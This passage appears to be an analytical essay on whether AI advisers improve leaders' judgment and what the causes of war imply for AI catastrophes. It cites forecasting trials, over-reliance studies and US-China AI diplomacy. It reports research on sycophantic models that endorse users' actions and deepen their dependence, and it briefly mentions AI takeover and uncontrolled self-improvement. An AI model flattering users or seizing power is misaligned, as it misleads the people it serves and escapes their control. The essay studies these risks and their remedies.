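The results for individual questions suggest an explanation. Each figure below is an average error on a scale that makes the questions comparable.

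| Question | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bad assistant helped most with flights, share prices and Bitcoin. Few people know even roughly how many flights are in operation or how fast the Bitcoin network computes, so a poor estimate of the right order of magnitude could be a big improvement. On migrants and the rouble, the two questions closest to international politics, the bad assistant barely helped or made answers slightly worse, while the good assistant helped with both. These comparisons are only suggestive, but they make it risky to conclude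 that any assistant is better than none. A minister estimating the chance of an attack already knows that the answer lies between 0 and 100 percent, so a poor estimate may help less there.

The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial compared two kinds of help and didn't test either against no help. Because each person took part on a single day, the trial also can't show whether anyone became a better forecaster.

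A smaller study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming 2026), found that the benefit depends on how people use the AI. In it, 77 students and other adults in Berkeley forecast events on a prediction market, some with a language model and some without. They worked in teams of three but gave individual answers. The table shows their Brier scores. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.250.

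| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people who had an AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without one and much worse than the models alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent to every question. Ming suggests that the model reinforced their reasoning instead of challenging it. That would be worrying because an official who already has a view is likely to use an AI this way.

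But that group had only nine people, and Ming sorted participants into groups afterward by how they had worked. People who reason badly may also be more likely to look for confirmation. The successful group was unusually curious and humble about its knowledge, so telling everyone to copy its method might achieve much less.

How the AI presents its advice may matter too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help on people doing a rating task. Most didn't improve their accuracy, but showing them the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected did, because they could better tell when to rely on the AI. This is a reason for intelligence services to require sources along with numerical estimates.

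Advice can also make each adviser more accurate while making the group less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work that found this effect. If five advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If all five instead copy an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, each becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 75 percent of the time. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a loss of group accuracy in their trial and found no consistent sign of it, perhaps because people used the chatbots in different ways.

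### Correcting beliefs and reaching agreement

Besides forecasting, AI may also help by correcting false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Evidence of such lasting change is rare, and the participants had held these false beliefs quite firmly. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. In a crisis nobody can tell the model which belief about the rival is false, and a model that is wrong could be just as persuasive.

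AI can also help people who disagree find words they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested a system that reads group members' opinions on a political question and drafts a joint statement. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Unlike rival governments, however, the participants had no reason to lie about what they wanted, and none had to give up territory. If governments have no bargaining range, better drafting won't create one.

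Neither study tested whether AI helps people understand an opponent. Such help might not reduce conflict, since in the perspective-taking experiments described earlier, imagining the rival's view often made people favour escalation.

### Over-reliance, flattery and ignored advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied when people trust AI too much or too little in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

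This result gives governments reason for caution if they plan to give officials a short introduction to AI, but it doesn't prove that such a course would do harm, because Horowitz and Kahn didn't randomly assign people's knowledge of AI. People who have learned a little about AI on their own may simply be more enthusiastic about it. The participants were also members of the public, and their task was to identify pictures, which is much simpler than judging a rival's intentions.

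An AI that flatters its user may be harder to guard against than one that makes mistakes, because people like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

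Participants in these experiments, none of whom led a country, became too certain that they were right and reluctant to make amends. Jervis and Van Evera found similar errors in the leaders of hostile states. A leader who asked an AI whether her ultimatum was reasonable would be asking the kind of question to which the models gave flattering answers. Her human advisers may also flatter her, so an AI would make matters worse only if it flattered her more than they did or if she trusted it more.

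Developers might be able to build an assistant that challenges people, but people may not want it. Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21 percent of people using ordinary models. But those who would otherwise have copied an answer were no more accurate than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

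Even accurate advice doesn't help if people ignore it. Schoenegger and colleagues mention an experiment by Agarwal and co-authors in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own.

A leader might do the same. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that an attack will succeed, would attack at anything above 70 percent, and receives a well-founded forecast of 40 percent. If she moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, her estimate improves to 80 percent, but she still attacks. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI company, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

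### Older remedies

Governments had ways of improving judgment long before language models, and some have better evidence behind them. The most encouraging evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with untrained volunteers in each of four yearly tournaments on geopolitical events. Each tournament ran for months, so the benefit lasted much longer than the lesson. Nobody has shown a similarly lasting benefit from the two-minute warning that Friedman gave officials. The training's effect can't be compared with that of the chatbot in Schoenegger's trial, because the two studies measured different kinds of error on different questions.

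Structured analysis has done less well. The best-known method is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and rejects those the evidence contradicts most. It turns Friedman's advice to compare several possibilities into a routine, and is supposed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

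Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. One group had recently learned the method and used it on a problem with a known correct answer, while another used no particular method. The first group was better at judging which information was useful, but its conclusions were slightly less accurate. The study used only one artificial task, and a method that doesn't improve the answer may still help a supervisor see how the analyst reached it. Still, this is a poor result for a technique that intelligence agencies recommend.

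Simple arithmetic worked much better in the same study. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and then averaging the analysts' answers, reduced the average error by 61 percent. An agency could do this today without changing how its analysts think. But averaging, like voting, leaves shared errors in place, so it would not have corrected the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

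Assigned dissent is meant to counter shared beliefs by making someone argue the other side. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared such appointed critics with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters did more to stimulate good thinking in the rest of the group. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part. The study measured the ideas people produced, not whether a decision turned out well. Most governments also can't obtain a sincere dissenter on demand.

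An official can easily tell a chatbot to attack her plan. But she will know it is objecting because she told it to, so she may discount its arguments, as Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted those of appointed critics. A trial could compare officials who receive the same objections from an AI, from an appointed critic and from a colleague who believes them, and record how many change their plans.

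## What the record of war implies for catastrophic uses of AI

Trials of that kind would help test the larger hope that AI advice could stop people from causing a catastrophe. A catastrophic use of AI is large-scale harm that people do through AI systems that follow their instructions. This differs from AI takeover, in which the systems themselves seize power against people's wishes. Writers who hope for better decisions usually have both dangers in mind.

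### The case for better-informed decisions

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, discusses AI's role in how people find things out and decide what to believe. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about that danger, he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of a takeover. He makes the same argument about human extinction, saying that very few powerful people want it and that he strongly suspects the rest could stop them from causing it.

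In *Project ideas*, Finnveden also describes an AI reasoning aid that could go through lists of common biases and counter each one as it arises. For example, if the first figure a minister hears is likely to pull her estimate towards it, the aid could give her an opposing figure. It could also search her stated views for contradictions, or show her how people with other ideologies would answer an argument.

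Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes similar assistants and also tools that do more than correct errors. Automated negotiators could examine both sides' secrets in confidence and find terms that both prefer to racing each other. AI inspectors could check whether a rival is keeping an agreement without revealing anything else they saw. If these tools worked, they would help with private information and commitment problems.

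*Good AI epistemics as an offramp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that honest and competent AI advisers might recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, as too dangerous. They might then advise people against it or help them arrange a pause.

None of these proposals depends on the history of war. Finnveden's argument starts from what people want, and it is stronger for extinction than for war. Wars often have a winner, and some leaders have preferred fighting to the peace on offer, whereas hardly anyone would gain from extinction. He could therefore be right about extinction even if error explained few wars. But "more than halve" is his personal estimate about AI takeover, and it doesn't apply to disasters that someone expects to benefit from, such as a coup.

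### Sceptical replies

One objection is that people often don't want to know the truth. A comment on *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* suggests that most of the task may be motivating people to try to understand things accurately. On Forethought's newsletter, a reader described good results as roughly people's willingness to understand multiplied by their ability to. If only 20 percent of leaders are willing, a tool that raises the share who are able from 50 to 90 percent raises the share who are both from 10 to 18 percent. The reader added that the two are related, since people may try harder when the truth is easier to find.

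Proponents accept much of this. Finnveden writes that political and self-serving forces already distort people's beliefs and won't go away on their own. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building useful tools will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones. Finnveden's best answer is to win that trust early. Both sides of a dispute may be willing to agree that an AI method is reliable before anyone knows which side it will favour. Once they know, the losing side has a reason to reject it. An early agreement would make that rejection more embarrassing but couldn't prevent it.

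He also worries that AI could make judgment worse. AI systems may become much more persuasive than people, so that users believe whatever the systems' owners want them to. Some users may ask their assistants to protect them from arguments they find repellent, including correct ones.

The strongest reply comes from the theory of war and applies even when people listen. Rational rivals can fight because they keep secrets from each other or because nobody can enforce their promises, and an aggressor is more dangerous when he understands his opponents. But neither point shows how often an AI catastrophe would happen without error, which depends on how the catastrophe comes about.

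### A race between rivals

States or companies could cause a catastrophe if they neglect safety to get ahead of each other. Suppose each of two rivals can race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 50 each. A catastrophe would lower each rival's payoff by 300, and is equally likely whether one or both race.

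If both leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, each will race whatever the other does. Racing alone is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 80,

compared with 50 for holding back together. If the rival races, joining in is worth 32.5 and holding back is worth −15.

Suppose an adviser convinces both leaders that the chance is really 20 percent. Racing alone is then worth only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so each would rather hold back if the other does. But if the rival races, racing too is worth −20 and holding back is worth −60. The leaders are now in Rousseau's stag hunt. Each should hold back only if they think the other is more than 57 percent likely to do the same.

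A leader might therefore race because she underestimates the chance of catastrophe or wrongly expects a cautious rival to race. But if she correctly thinks there is only an even chance that her rival will hold back, she will race without making any error. Accurate advice about the danger would help only if she also had some reason to trust her rival.

Trust between the United States and China is "very low", according to Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She said in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that neither country has much incentive to restrict itself if it doesn't believe the other will do the same. This distrust is mistaken only if the other country would restrict itself.

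Public statements give some idea of what American leaders believe. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trying to build its own AI chips and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. His remarks don't suggest that the government overrates China's chips, and a lead of many years might leave time for caution. But a country with worse chips can still build good models, and Bessent had a reason to say that export controls were working.

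President Trump said of the race, "Whoever wins, that side wins." If he means that the loser gets nothing, he may be underestimating what both countries could gain by holding back. In the example, that error could cause a race even if he judged China's progress and intentions correctly.

There is less evidence about Chinese leaders. Days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Washington tightened its chip restrictions, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* called the growing controls a spiral. But the newspaper reported that officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions within Trump's administration. If so, they attributed a hostile act to circumstances, the opposite of the fundamental attribution error.

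The two governments have also begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent later said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share ways of testing advanced models. The next round was due by November, but it isn't clear whether it took place. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

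Talks like these could correct a mistaken belief that the other side doesn't care about safety. They will do less to correct mistaken beliefs about capabilities. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has as much reason to say little as Washington has to attend.

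Companies rarely disclose what they believe about each other's progress, but some of their leaders clearly know about the danger. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Wang may still underestimate the risk, or may think that his company makes the race safer, but he would learn nothing from being told that the risk exists.

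### Escalation that nobody wanted

False beliefs matter more when a crisis escalates even though neither side wants war. For that to happen, at least one government must usually believe, wrongly, that the other is about to attack. Its reasoning may still be sound. In Kydd's model, an unbiased state sometimes attacks a neighbour that was only frightened.

An AI reasoning aid could help most when officials have the right evidence and misread it. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is

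(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

An officer who thinks an alarm is 99 percent reliable may believe, when it sounds, that an attack is almost certain. An AI aid could correct this mistake in a second if someone had given it a sensible estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and if the officer had time to listen.

Military AI may leave commanders less time to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, so this danger is plausible but poorly understood.

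Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the summit included the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human involvement doesn't prevent misperception, since humans made every decision in July 1914. Human involvement would help more if it gave leaders time to contact each other. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and avoiding miscalculation, the state-run Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

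### Reckless deployment

The head of an AI company might be too confident in a model's safeguards and release it even though it can help people design dangerous viruses. Similar overconfidence contributed to the invasion of Ukraine, and this seems to be the kind of mistake that good advice should prevent. But she may also take the risk knowingly, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

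Suppose someone deciding whether to release an AI model would gain 100 from a safe release. In a catastrophe, she would lose 1,000 and the world would lose 100,000. If she considers only herself, she should release the model when the chance of catastrophe is below about 9 percent, but counting everyone's losses lowers that threshold to about 0.1 percent.

Suppose she puts the chance at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent. Correcting this serious error won't stop her, because 5 percent is still below her limit. If the real chance were 15 percent, the correction would stop her. Her overconfidence is therefore necessary for the release only when the true risk is higher than she would knowingly accept. In the first case, making her company liable for more of the harm would do more good than a better forecast.

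### Deliberate attacks and seizures of power

A person who wants to kill many people or take over a country can decide to attack without misjudging anything. Advice could still deter him if he overrates his chances. Suppose he would attack if his chance of success were above 50 percent, and he believes it is 60 percent when it is really 30. An honest adviser who told him the real figure would stop the attack. But if the adviser also showed him how to fix his plan and raised the real chance to 55 percent, he would go ahead, and he would be more likely to succeed than if he had received no advice.

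Developers can train an AI system to refuse to help with an obvious attack. Strategic questions are harder to screen, because a plotter and a legitimate minister may both want to know how rivals will react or where a plan is weakest. *AI Tools for Existential Security* warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that commitment tools could help people extort others with credible threats.

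The error that makes an attack possible may instead be made by the people who could have stopped it, as in the deterrence model. Finnveden's claim about extinction assumes that powerful people could restrain the few who want it. If they could, better judgment would help by getting these powerful people to take the threat seriously. Forethought also suggests monitoring whether anyone is building extremely destructive weapons, and screening to stop people from making new pandemic viruses. These measures could work without changing the attacker's mind.

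### An illustrative estimate

A simple formula shows how much depends on the share of catastrophes that require an error:

share prevented = share in which error is necessary × share of those errors that the aid corrects × share of users who heed the advice.

If the three shares are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, AI advice prevents 12 percent of catastrophes. If the share in which error is necessary is 0.2 instead of 0.6, AI advice prevents only 4 percent. These numbers are invented, because the evidence on wars and AI aids doesn't provide real ones.

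The first share also depends on how common each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose error is necessary in 40 percent of races, 80 percent of unwanted escalations, 50 percent of reckless deployments and 10 percent of deliberate attacks. If all four are equally common, the average is 45 percent and advice prevents 9 percent of catastrophes. If half of all catastrophes are deliberate and the rest are split evenly among the other three kinds, advice prevents just under 7 percent.

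Multiplying the shares is correct only if each is measured among the cases that remain after the one before. The last share should therefore be the percentage of people about to cause a catastrophe who would heed a correct warning. This may be much lower than the percentage of all users who take advice, because the overconfidence that makes a leader dangerous can also make her ignore the aid. If 40 percent of all users listen but only 10 percent of the dangerous ones do, the result falls from 12 to 3 percent.

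The effect of advice also depends on how many leaders must change their minds. With the original figures, the chance that the aid corrects a given leader and she listens is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If two rivals respond independently and both must change course, the chance that they do is 4 percent, and advice prevents 2.4 percent of catastrophes. If either rival could prevent the catastrophe alone, the chance that at least one changes course is 36 percent, and advice prevents about 22 percent. A race looks more like the first case, and an exchange of strikes that one side could stop by waiting looks more like the second.

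The formula leaves out the harm that the aid might do. Suppose there would be 100 catastrophes without it, 30 of them deliberate. An aid that prevented 12 of the 100 would do no good overall if it also increased the number of successful deliberate attacks by 40 percent. If it prevented only 4, a 13 percent increase would cancel the benefit. The aid might also help defenders, so its net effect could be good or bad.

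### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Only governments and a few armed groups can start a major war, but many more people may be able to misuse AI. Suppose 1,000 people or organisations each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. If advice reduced each actor's risk by 12 percent, that chance would fall only to about 59 percent. With so many actors, the overall risk depends mostly on the least careful few, who may never seek advice.

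Events may also move faster than they did in 1914, when a month passed between the assassination and the first declaration of war. An AI adviser can work quickly, but the leader still has to understand its advice and decide whether to trust it. Finnveden adds that AI may become dangerous before it becomes good at analysing the danger. Forethought recommends speeding up the development of protective tools, because even a few months could determine whether they arrive before the danger does.

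Secrecy could make errors more common and harder to correct. Satellites can photograph tanks near a border, but they can't show what a new AI model can do. A government may count a rival's chips and still know little about its software. Better reasoning can't supply the missing facts, but inspections might if both sides allowed them.

Historians can compare many wars, but no AI catastrophe on the scale these writers fear has happened. Finnveden notes that developers would not have enough known outcomes to train models on forecasts more than a year ahead. He suggests training a model on nothing from the last 30 or even 300 years and using it to test which kinds of reasoning work over long periods. This could avoid the problem that today's models have been trained on accounts of how the July 1914 crisis ended.

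Training a model that has no knowledge of the First World War would be hard. Developers would need enormous amounts of artificial text to make up for the shortage of old documents, and the models generating that text could include information about later events. If developers succeeded, researchers could ask the model what Austria-Hungary's ultimatum would lead to. A good answer would be evidence that the model could forecast a war, but weaker evidence that it could foresee the effects of a technology that nobody had used before.
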